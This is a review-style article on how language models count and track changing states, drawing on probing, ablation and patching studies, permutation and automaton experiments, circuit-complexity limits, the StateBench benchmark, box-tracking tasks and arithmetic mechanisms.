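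The separator's effect is the least understood part. The finger account is compatible with it, because the first version found that changing the symbol changes which features are involved. But the account doesn't predict which symbols will impair counting, or explain why section signs raise gpt-oss-120b's capacity and lower gpt-oss-20b's. Crowding could explain the difference if section signs push the states further apart in gpt-oss-120b and closer together in gpt-oss-20b. If failed delivery is the cause, the states should be equally distinct with either separator.

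gpt-oss-20b can count up to 36 items separated by commas but only 5 separated by section signs, so at 20 items it succeeds with commas and fails with section signs. Researchers could train a separate probe on each 20-item version to find out whether the section signs prevent an exact count from forming or only keep it from reaching the answer.

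## Does writing out the steps remove the limit?

Writing out the steps gets around a model's fixed depth, but two studies seem to conflict on whether this helps it count. When Shan and colleagues scattered up to 20 records through long passages, written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 groups of models. Dai and Fan gave models a row of identical items and found that reasoning left the median counting capacity unchanged, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens.

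### Finding records all at once or one at a time

Without reasoning, models can count only a few of Shan and colleagues' records, each of which is a sentence giving one city's audit score. In 1,000-token passages, median accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

To see what reasoning changes, Shan and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer immediately, some attention heads attend to many records at once from the last token of the prompt, which the researchers call *broad retrieval*. They score each head h by

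$$B_h=\frac{M_h\,e^{H_h}}{N},\qquad H_h=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\log p_j$$

M_h is the share of the head's attention that falls on the N records, and p_j is the part of that share that goes to record j. e^{H_h} is the effective number of records the head attends to. If a head divides its attention evenly among 5 of 10 records, e^{H_h} is 5 and the head covers half of them. The highest-scoring heads covered about 80% of the records. Switching these heads off changed the answer by an average of 55% of the true count in Qwen and 25% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads in the same layers.

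With reasoning on, the models list the records one by one. Before each new entry, some attention heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage, which is called *targeted retrieval*. In one example, a Qwen head gave the next record about 90% of the attention it paid to all ten records. Switching off the heads that do this most made Qwen miss the next record 60 percentage points more often, and Gemma 80 points more often. Switching off random heads increased misses by only 10 points for Qwen and 7 for Gemma.

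Running counts are also easier to tell apart in the written list than in the passage. Shan and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each running count, then assigned each new state to the count with the nearest average. In Qwen, this identified the right count 46% of the time at the records in the passage and 98% of the time at the entries in the list. The 98% overstates the improvement. It comes from traces selected for being correct, complete and numbered, so the classifier may be picking up the visible numbers. Across a much broader set of traces, Qwen improved modestly, from 46% without reasoning to 59% with it, while Gemma rose from 40% to 72%.

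### Continuing from a transplanted step

Shan and colleagues next tested whether the hidden states in the list guide the model to the next record. In lists without numbers, they replaced the states of one entry with those of the entry after it. If the model has just listed the third record, it receives the states of the fourth. If these states guide the model, it should then skip the fourth record and write the fifth.

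Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched in the entry's own states instead, Qwen skipped ahead in none of the trials and Gemma in 2. After a successful skip, the next record was also correct in all 24 cases for Qwen and in 20 of 21 for Gemma.

Shan and colleagues describe the transplanted states as counter states, but the states also carry the name of a city. A model could continue correctly by finding what follows Beijing in the passage, without knowing that Beijing was fourth. Transplants in the other direction give some reason to doubt that the states work purely as a counter. They made Qwen repeat an earlier record in 29 of 30 trials, but Qwen then moved on to the right record in only 5 of those 29. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the list to find where to resume, but weaker evidence that it does so by keeping count.

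The final answer depends on the list in the written reasoning rather than on the original passage. Once the reasoning was finished, setting the hidden states of the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Zeroing the hidden states of the reasoning instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. That removes both the records' names and any numbers, so the test doesn't show which of the two the answer depends on.

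The list doesn't have to contain numbers. With the built-in reasoning mode off, Shan and colleagues asked both models for plain bullet points followed by a total. Qwen listed every record in order and gave the right total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so for 229. Each passage had at most ten records. The models still had to count their bullet points, but they no longer had to search 10,000 tokens at the same time.

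### Building a count or reading one out

Reasoning could help because it builds a count that an immediate answer lacks, or because it gives the model a better way to output one it already has. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tried to separate these possibilities. They showed seven models one letter per turn of a conversation, then asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Each model answered twice from the same conversation, once immediately and once after reasoning. The researchers then estimated how much each letter influenced the answer:

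$$y=b+\sum_{i=1}^{T}w_i\,x_i$$

Here y is the model's preference for A over B, and x_i is +1 if the i-th letter was A and −1 if it was B. A correct total counts every letter equally, so the weights w_i should all be the same.

When the models answered immediately, the last few letters influenced the answer far more than the rest, but reasoning first made the letters' influence nearly equal. The reasoning also got longer as the number of letters grew, and its length depended much less on how close the two totals were. If the models were only reading out a finished count, a longer sequence would probably not need longer reasoning. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down partial counts, which also suggests that they were building the total.

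The task doesn't require an exact count, however. In the standard 40-letter version, one letter leads by about four, so a model can miscount by one and still choose correctly. The results show that reasoning uses the whole sequence, but not that it counts the letters exactly.

### How small errors add up

Counting one record at a time has a weakness of its own, because every step has to succeed. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of getting through N steps is

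$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

| Failure rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

Shan and colleagues fitted a version of this formula that also allows for failures unrelated to the number of records. For record counts left out of the fit, it predicted median accuracy to within about 4 percentage points. But they estimated γ from final answers, so a good fit doesn't show that individual steps fail independently. The formula was also much worse at predicting accuracy on longer passages. They fitted it to passages of up to 20,000 tokens, using a simple trend in γ, and then applied it to passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens. Its predictions for Qwen3-32B were off by about 44 percentage points.

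Some of those failures were not caused by accumulated errors. With a single record in a passage of 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 22 of 30 trials without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the model reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens, often while repeating itself.

Independent slips can't explain the collapse in accuracy on rows of identical items either. Under this formula, a row must become about seven times as long for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, fell that far within an increase of nine items, at a length of about 100.

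### Some models gain and others lose

The median for identical items did not change, but results varied widely between models. Across Dai and Fan's 77 pairs, the middle half changed by between −3 and +7 items. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

Part of the problem was the output limit. In 16 pairs, the reasoning model ran out of its 8,192 tokens before its wrong answers revealed a boundary. Dai and Fan tested these 16 again with four times as many tokens, including:

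| Model | Without reasoning | Reasoning, 8,192 tokens | Reasoning, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | at least 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0813) | 36 | at least 96 | 121 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | at least 56 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | at least 45 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 | at least 40 |

The larger limit raised the median change from 0 to 1 item; 39 models gained and 28 lost. Ten of the 16 models still have no measured boundary, so their true capacity with reasoning could be higher.

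More tokens alone probably wouldn't help much. Writing out a row once takes three or four tokens per item, but in six models that Dai and Fan looked at closely, the reasoning used 9 to 230 per item even at lengths the models could count. Just past those lengths, the reasoning often grew until it reached the token limit. Gemma 4 26B first used up all 32,768 tokens on a row of 41 items, which it could count without reasoning.

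When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote out its steps, it could count at least 80 identical items, up from 12. The models that gained most had counted very poorly when they answered immediately. Dai and Fan suggest that reasoning replaces the silent count with a written method that has its own limit. If so, whether reasoning helps or hurts depends on which method can count further.

### Can the model find its place again?

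Dai and Fan argue that the results conflict because a city's name shows the model where to resume, while a number written partway through a row of a's does not.

They tested this with three tasks in which every step has a recognisable place. A pointer chain is a shuffled list of links between words, which the model has to follow to the end. In the running-total task, the model applies a list of additions and subtractions to a starting value. The third task is a small automaton, a machine with four states in which each input word determines the next state. The table gives the largest number of steps each model could handle, with 320 as the longest test:

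| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Pointer chain | 299 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Running total | at least 320 | at least 320 | 276 |
| Automaton | at least 320 | at least 320 | at least 320 |

The running total is the most informative comparison, because counting is a running total in which every change is +1. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors in running totals of up to 320 updates but lost count of identical items at 89, so addition can't be what limits its counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash's results don't support the explanation, because its running total failed at a shorter length than its count.

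Object tracking also fits the explanation, since each swap names the objects involved and reasoning raised capacity in 12 of 13 models. But all these tasks differ from a row of a's in more than one way, so a more direct test would give each model two rows of the same length, one of identical items and one in which every word is different, and compare how much reasoning helps on each.

### Copying and grouping

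Numbering a copy of the row, or marking the row off in tens, seems to require the same ability the model lacks when counting, which is keeping track of the letters it has already dealt with. GPT-4.1's miscopied row of u's is an example of how this can go wrong.

Yet one of Dai and Fan's copying results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model that copied up to 448 identical items exactly had a counting capacity of only 89. To stop at the right place, it must have tracked its position in the row, although nothing in the text distinguished one item from the next. If it had numbered each item as it copied, it should have been able to count several hundred.

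Dai and Fan attribute the longer reach of copying to the model's ability to check each new token against the source. The model might do this with an attention head that finds the next item by looking back a fixed distance, since each token in an exact copy comes the same number of tokens after its counterpart in the original. Numbers between the letters would change that distance at every step. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking the same model to copy a row with and without a fixed filler word after each letter.

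A written list can also help when the items don't have unique names. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count three target letters in scrambled passages of 256 characters. One learned to list each target letter as it found it, without numbers, and reached 95% accuracy. The other learned to answer directly and reached 21%. The same letters occurred repeatedly, so the first model couldn't find its place from the last letter it had listed alone. It could also use the different characters around that letter, but in a row of a's the surrounding characters are all the same.

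Copying errors may also explain some of the missing hundreds. The model that dropped whole blocks in the copying test had a counting capacity of 352, which matches Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini may therefore drop a block of 100 when it copies the row in its reasoning.

### What models write when they miscount

Dai and Fan also retrieved the stored reasoning behind 1,728 answers and, with help from a language model, classified all 697 wrong ones:

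| What went wrong in the reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|
| The model named an answer first and then confirmed it | 57 |
| It described a method without carrying it out | 47 |
| It counted an inaccurate copy of the row | 26 |
| It kept numbering past the end of the row | 96 |
| It stopped numbering at a round total | 125 |
| It got the size of the last group wrong | 95 |
| It used a valid formula with a number it hadn't measured | 56 |
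| It repeated its checks until it ran out of tokens | 140 |
| It never gave the number it had worked out | 55 |

In 247 of these answers, the model counted its own output instead of the row, as expected if it couldn't match the two. In one case, it numbered up to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the row. The 95 errors in the last group show why grouping doesn't solve the problem. A model can write complete groups of ten without using the row, but the correct size of the last group depends on how many items are left.

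The other half of the errors are less clearly cases of a model losing its place. Many models may not be using their reasoning to count. In 434 of the 697 wrong answers, the number didn't follow from anything in the visible reasoning. Similarly, 30 of 80 correct answers beyond the models' usual capacity came without any item-by-item count. One model gave up at 93, then answered 198, which was correct. Apparently, it either reached that count without writing it out or made a lucky guess.

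This would be a simpler reason why reasoning so often makes no difference, since a model that answers from its silent count will have much the same limit however much it writes. But the visible reasoning is incomplete evidence, because some providers show only a summary, which could leave out steps the model wrote.

### Splitting the row in advance

In their 2026 study of longer lists, Hasani and colleagues gave models the landmarks that a row of identical items lacks. They divided each list into parts with vertical bars, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple", and asked the model to write the count for each part and then add the counts. Parts had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for the stronger closed ones. These are the accuracies on the longest lists, which had 41 to 50 items for the first three models and 91 to 100 for the other two:

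| Model | Plain list, answer only | Plain list, written steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Hasani and colleagues conclude that models need both the split list and the written steps. That fits four of the five models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved greatly with either one alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved greatly with splitting alone, and at these lengths it did worse with written steps (52%) than without them (75%).

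In Qwen2.5 7B, the running count restarts at each bar. Using CountScope, Hasani and colleagues found each part's total mainly at its last item and last comma. When the model writes "part 2: 4", attention heads in the middle and late layers move the count from those tokens to the text. When the researchers blocked heads one at a time, they found that one head in layer 22 mattered most for the partial counts and another in the same layer mattered most for the final sum.

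The count's restart at each part also explains why splitting a list can hurt when the model has to answer immediately. The count never gets higher than the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3's wrong answers equaled that size, but only 13% of Qwen's did.

Experiments that swapped hidden states between two lists confirmed that the final sum depends on the hidden states of the written steps. Suppose the parts of one list have 7, 4 and 8 items and those of another have 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the states that carry the second count should change the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. In the experiments, which used four parts per list, the model's answers changed in this way.

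Hasani and colleagues argue that this procedure removes any fixed upper limit, provided that each part is small enough for the model to count. Their results show that small parts don't guarantee this. Qwen's accuracy fell from 95% on lists of 11 to 20 items to 24% on lists of 41 to 50, although the parts were no larger. The first figure implies that it counted about 97.5% of the parts correctly. At that rate, it should count all six parts of a longer list correctly about 86% of the time. Addition errors explain some of the difference, but a large gap remains, because Qwen added its partial counts correctly 86% of the time overall.

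The later parts must therefore be harder to count or harder to find. The bars separating the parts are identical, like the apples, so to count part 5 the model has to find the fifth stretch between bars. If the later parts are harder to find, giving each part its own name, such as a colour or a city, should help. Hasani and colleagues also expect splitting to work only when the parts are nearly independent, as in counting, where the total for one part doesn't depend on the parts before it.

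## How do models keep track of other changing states?

Unlike in counting, the order of the steps matters when objects change places. In a row of cups, swapping the cups in first and second place, then those in second and third place, moves the first cup to third place. Doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to second place. A network therefore can't track the cups just by counting how often each swap occurred.

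A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a set of objects, and *composing* permutations means working out their combined effect. This is the standard test case for state tracking, partly because many other tasks reduce to it.

### Eight swaps in three levels

Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE, and eight swaps exchange the objects in these places: 1↔2, 2↔3, 4↔5, 1↔4, 3↔5, 2↔4, 1↔3 and 4↔5. After each swap in turn, the order becomes BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, ECABD, ECDBA, EBDCA, DBECA and finally DBEAC. A network that handled one swap per layer would need eight layers for this sequence and 100 for 100 swaps.

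The model can save layers by combining the swaps before applying them to the objects. A combined rearrangement can be written as a list that gives, for each place, the number of the place its object came from. The first two swaps together are 23145, because the object from place 2 moves to place 1, the one from place 3 to place 2, and the one from place 1 to place 3.

| Level | Combined rearrangements |
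|---|---|
| Pairs of swaps | 23145, 52314, 14523, 32154 |
| Groups of four | 53124, 54132 |
| All eight | 42513 |

Combining 23145 with 52314 means reading each digit of 52314 as a position in 23145. The fifth digit of 23145 is 5, the second is 3, the third is 1, the first is 2 and the fourth is 4, which gives 53124. The final result, 42513, turns ABCDE into DBEAC, the same order as before.

The network can combine the eight swaps into four pairs at the same time, then into two groups of four, then into one group of eight, so only three steps have to happen in sequence. Each further level doubles the number of swaps, and seven levels cover 128. This works because composition is associative, meaning that (ab)(cd) gives the same result as doing a, b, c and d in turn.

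The intermediate values also differ from those of a step-by-step method. The value 54132 describes what the last four swaps would do to any starting order, but the objects are never in the order EDACB. A probe that tests only for the current order of the objects would miss this value.

### Two algorithms that trained models learn

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which method models learn. They trained small models, mainly the 12-layer Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order.

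Some models learned what Li and colleagues call the associative algorithm, which resembles the scheme above except that every position builds its own block. After layer l, the hidden state at each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations up to that point.

Other models learned a parity-associative algorithm. A permutation's *parity* is whether producing it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Eight swaps always give an even permutation, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models compute the parity in their early layers, with attention heads that attend mainly to the odd permutations in the sequence. They then find the rest of the answer by combining blocks. Computing the parity is a very simple kind of counting, because the network only has to track whether the number of odd permutations is even or odd.

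Researchers can distinguish the two algorithms using probes. In both kinds of model, the share of final orders that a probe could decode rose roughly exponentially with depth. But a probe could decode parity from the early layers only in the parity-associative models. Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity. After about the second layer, a probe on these models gave the correct order a probability of about one third, as expected if the hidden state contained only the parity.

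Li and colleagues also ran a patching test. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the answer, and then restored the original hidden states of the first t positions at one layer. If a model uses the associative algorithm on eight permutations, restoring two positions after layer 1 should be enough to recover the original answer, because the second position holds the pair that contains the changed permutation. After layer 2, the patch has to cover the first four positions, and after layer 3, all eight. The associative models showed this doubling.

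The parity-associative models showed the same pattern when the original and changed sequences ended in the same parity. When the parities differed, patches after the early layers left the model with the wrong parity, because the last position had already computed the parity. Li and colleagues point out that a model could show these patterns without using exactly these algorithms, but the patterns are strong evidence against a model that follows the objects one permutation at a time.

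Both kinds of model stay accurate up to about the sequence length they trained on, and then their accuracy drops steeply. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full order falls below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, the parity stays correct at longer lengths than the full order does. The experiment shows that these errors in the full order come from losing one intermediate value, the part of the permutation that remains once the parity is known.

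Associative models generally handle longer sequences than parity-associative ones. Li and colleagues trained five models on progressively longer sequences, and after training on sequences of 25 permutations, only the associative models could already handle 50. Which algorithm a model learns can be a matter of luck, since changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed the result.

### Shortcuts to automata

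Pairwise combination works for much more than swaps. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

$$q_t=\delta(q_{t-1},\sigma_t)$$

A light switch is an automaton with two states, and so is a program that remembers whether it is inside a quotation. Each input acts as a function from states to states, and function composition is associative. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* to prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton for T steps with a number of layers proportional to log T. They call a solution a *shortcut* if its number of layers grows more slowly than T.

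For some automata, the depth doesn't have to grow. Whether a light is on depends only on whether the number of presses is even, so one layer can track this if attention adds up the presses and the MLP block turns the sum into "even" or "odd". A variable that a program keeps overwriting is also easy to track, because a head only has to find the most recent write. Liu and colleagues prove that networks of fixed depth can simulate every *solvable* automaton, meaning one built from such counters and memory units.

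They also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, including permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Training was unstable, though, and many runs did much worse.

The shortcuts broke easily outside the training data. When half of the inputs in training were presses of the switch, accuracy fell on sequences of the same length with many more or many fewer presses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model counts the presses correctly, then looks up whether the total is even in a learned table with gaps at rare totals. If so, the correct total reaches an MLP block that never learned to map it to even or odd. Recurrent networks, which flip a stored state at each press and never compute the total, made no such errors.

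### Why five objects may need more depth than four

The number of objects matters because of a result in circuit complexity, the study of how large and how deep a network of logic gates must be to solve a problem. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits use *threshold gates*, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ allows depth to grow logarithmically with input length, but each gate has only two inputs.

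In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Barrington had shown in 1986 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) combines these results to show that, if some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, no such transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

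Barrington's proof uses rearrangements of objects to do logic. Suppose you do rearrangement x, then y, then undo x, then undo y. If x and its reversal are left out, y and its reversal cancel, and the objects return to where they started. The same happens if y and its reversal are left out. The objects can end up in a different order only if both x and y are present, so the sequence works like a logical AND. With five objects, one can choose x and y so that the result is a rearrangement of the same kind, which can then be used as a step in a larger sequence. Because these sequences can be nested to any depth, rearranging five objects is enough to evaluate any logical formula.

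With four objects, the nesting ends at the third level. Every remainder at the first level is an even permutation, the remainders of those belong to a set of only four permutations, and at the third level everything cancels. A network can instead track four objects with a short chain of counters, one counting modulo 3 and three counting modulo 2, where later counters depend on earlier ones. The number of layers this takes doesn't depend on the number of swaps.

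Nobody seems to have proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still listed the separation as an assumption. Proving that explicit problems lie outside TC⁰ has been extremely hard. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that researchers lack strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three.

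Complexity theory is changing fast, however, and the conjecture may be settled soon. In late November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹. A day later, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) described AI systems settling one old question in the field after another within days.

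Even a proof would explain few of the errors that researchers observe. Threshold gates are good at counting, and tracking four objects requires only counters, so both tasks lie on the easy side of the line. The barrier therefore can't be why models fail at them. It also doesn't explain failures on short sequences of swaps among five objects, because a hundred swaps need only seven levels of pairwise combination, and Liu and colleagues' networks learned to handle that many.

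### Overwriting, incrementing and swapping variables

Comparing errors on easier and harder tasks can help test how much the complexity barrier matters in practice. The November 2026 study of state tracking sorts tasks into four levels, which correspond to things a program can do with a variable. In its benchmark, StateBench, the easier tasks are versions of the hardest with the swaps replaced, so the number of variables and the positions of the updates stay the same.

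| Update | Example | Transformers trained on the task | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Learn the trained lengths | Strong |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learn the trained lengths | Strong |
| Change by its own value | x = x + 5 | Learn the trained lengths | Fall to chance on long inputs |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | Don't fully learn even the trained lengths | Fall to chance on long inputs |

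The frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) fell to chance level on the last two kinds of task when the input was between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. Adding 5 to a variable, with the result wrapping round at a maximum value (third row), is a solvable task that a fixed-depth transformer could in principle handle at any length. The models failed at both this task and swaps, so something other than the complexity barrier must limit them on this task.

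The transformers trained from scratch had 275 million parameters and processed sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Their failure to learn swaps within that range seems to contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose small networks learned five-object permutations almost perfectly. Training probably explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, gave the network the correct state after every step, while StateBench trained its models on sequences that ended with the final state. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states during training, their transformers also often failed to find a good solution, but recurrent networks did not.

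Recurrent models also did better on StateBench. Models built on Gated DeltaNet, a design that updates a stored matrix at each token, handled the first three kinds of update for up to 64,000 steps, 250 times the length of the longest training sequence. The best of them handled swaps up to about ten times the training length.

Swap problems with higher *sensitivity* were harder even for models that had learned the task. Sensitivity is the number of steps at which changing a variable's value would alter the final result. When a program overwrites a variable, its earlier values no longer matter, so a model can safely discard them. Increments and swaps keep earlier steps relevant until the end, so an error at any step is enough to make the answer wrong.

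Wording also affects performance. Pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters did far better when StateBench worded a sequence of updates like a well-known long-text test than when it worded the same sequence as changes to spreadsheet cells. On sequences of swaps, these models performed at chance at every length and in every format.

### Boxes that a model never updates

Training a network on millions of permutations may produce an algorithm that ordinary language models don't have. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for step-by-step updating in pretrained models that read plain English, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their texts give the contents of seven boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the".

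CodeLlama 13B evidently gathers information about one box when the question arrives, rather than keeping a record of all the boxes as it reads. With such a record, a probe on its final hidden state should be able to locate every object, but probes located less than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing would give about 12%. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Tang and colleagues also found that the box's earlier contents did not become readable in earlier layers, so the final position seems to combine all the changes to the box at once rather than layer by layer.

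These prompts always name the box last, and models might use a different mechanism if the prompt named it first. Hasani and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B counted step by step when the question came before the list, but apparently not when it came after.

A model that combines the changes at once needs a way to handle removals. CodeLlama attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name in the sentence that removes it, which later makes the object a less likely answer. Tang and colleagues erased the tag from the hidden states by projecting out the directions their probe used. The model then listed the removed object as if it were still in the box. Erasing the same information at the box number did not have this effect, so the tag marks the object as gone from everywhere, not just from one box.

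In the original test, each object appears in only one box, so this shortcut never causes an error. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text in which it should, with 300 examples of each:

| Situation | Wrongly omits the object: CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B | Errors fixed by erasing the tag: CodeLlama | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
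| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first two predictions held in both models. Correctly predicting new errors is stronger evidence for a mechanism than explaining known ones. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever single layer worked best. Llama's 50% in the last row is based on about three errors.

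In these cases, the model never computed the contents of the box after each step, so it had no intermediate value to lose. The last row shows the drawback most clearly. Whether the peach is there depends on which came first, the removal or the return, and a tag that only marks it as removed doesn't record the order, so erasing the tag helps much less. Llama's near-perfect score shows that a larger model can get the order right, but not how.

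### Writing down each state

If a model writes out the current state after each input, it needs neither a shortcut nor a tag, because the next forward pass only has to find that state and the next input and apply δ once.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write the current state after each step, with attention that favoured recent tokens so that the last written state was easy to find. These models stayed perfectly accurate on sequences longer than those in training and on sequences with unusual numbers of switch presses. The same architecture had failed both tests when it had to answer directly. Since the written state is always "on" or "off", the model never has to handle an unfamiliar total.

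In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the mechanism inside models that use chain-of-thought as a finite automaton. This description fits a network that applies the same rule on every pass, whereas both of Li and colleagues' algorithms combine many steps before any state appears. As with written counts, one wrong state can make all the later ones wrong.

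Tang and colleagues offer another reason why writing helps. The information they could read at the box numbers faded as the text added more operations, and shorter steps give it less time to fade. This explanation fits additions better than removals. The model uses the information at the box number to recall that an object has entered a box, but for removals it uses a "removed" tag at the object's name, where the signal stayed fairly stable.

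### Addition as rotation

In arithmetic, the intermediate values are numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that language models represent a number as a helix, which combines a position along a line with positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12.

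Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. A network can't read off and add angles directly, because it stores each position as a cosine and a sine. It needs the equivalent of

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

and a matching formula for the sine. In the model they analysed most closely, the MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. The MLP blocks of layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, then convert that helix into logits. At some layers, the helix for the sum described the final token's hidden states better than a general-purpose summary with three times as many dimensions. Two other models also used a helix for the sum.

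This code resembles the circles that Todd and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, and it would allow the same kind of error, an answer that is off by ten but has the right last digit. The geometry doesn't show how often that happens. Adding two numbers is a single step, so this mechanism alone doesn't explain what happens to a running total over hundreds of steps.

### Multiplication and the missing carry

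Multiplying longer numbers requires a true running state. If a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, long multiplication computes a sum for each column k:

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+\left\lfloor\frac{s_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The last digit of s_k goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 47 × 86:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Sum | Digit written |
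|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 4,042. If the network carries 7 into the hundreds column instead of 8, it will get 3,942, which is 100 too low but has the right last two digits. This error also changes the leading digit from 4 to 3, so a model that writes the leading digit first has to work out every carry before it writes anything.

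*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares ordinary training with implicit chain of thought, a method in which the model first learns from written steps that are gradually removed during training. The model trained this way multiplied correctly without writing out any steps. The researchers examined its internal workings and found that it had learned which distant digits each part of the answer depends on. Models trained the ordinary way, on questions and answers, didn't learn these dependencies.

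Without these intermediate values, a network can't compute the right column sums, so it gets the later digits wrong. A transformer can learn the method with different training, so the failure can't come from the architecture alone. This matches the results on permutations, where models learned far more easily when training included the state after every step.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way we write numbers. If the products of the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each cell depends only on its neighbours, and the paper reports that a network with 321 parameters can then multiply by repeating one local rule. The formula above supports part of this, since each column depends only on its own products and the carry from the column before. But a language model receives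 both numbers as a single sequence of tokens, so it still has to combine digits that are far apart. Repeating a local rule also takes more steps as the numbers get longer, and a model that answers immediately has only as many steps as it has layers.

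## Do counting and other sequential tasks fail for the same reason?

Networks trained on swaps combine the swaps in pairs, while CodeLlama marks removed objects with a tag, so models don't handle every changing state in the same way. These tasks and counting could still depend on one limited ability, such as keeping a running value up to date. Similar errors are weak evidence for this, because unrelated faults can produce them too. A better test is to change something inside a model and check whether performance on both tasks changes.

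### Transplanting a running count

Dai and Fan tested three open models to see whether they continue a count from hidden states copied from another row. Suppose one row has 12 items and the donor row has 20. The researchers copy the hidden states of the donor's last items over those of the shorter row, then add three new items. A model that continues from the copied states should answer 23, and one that goes back to the text should answer 15.

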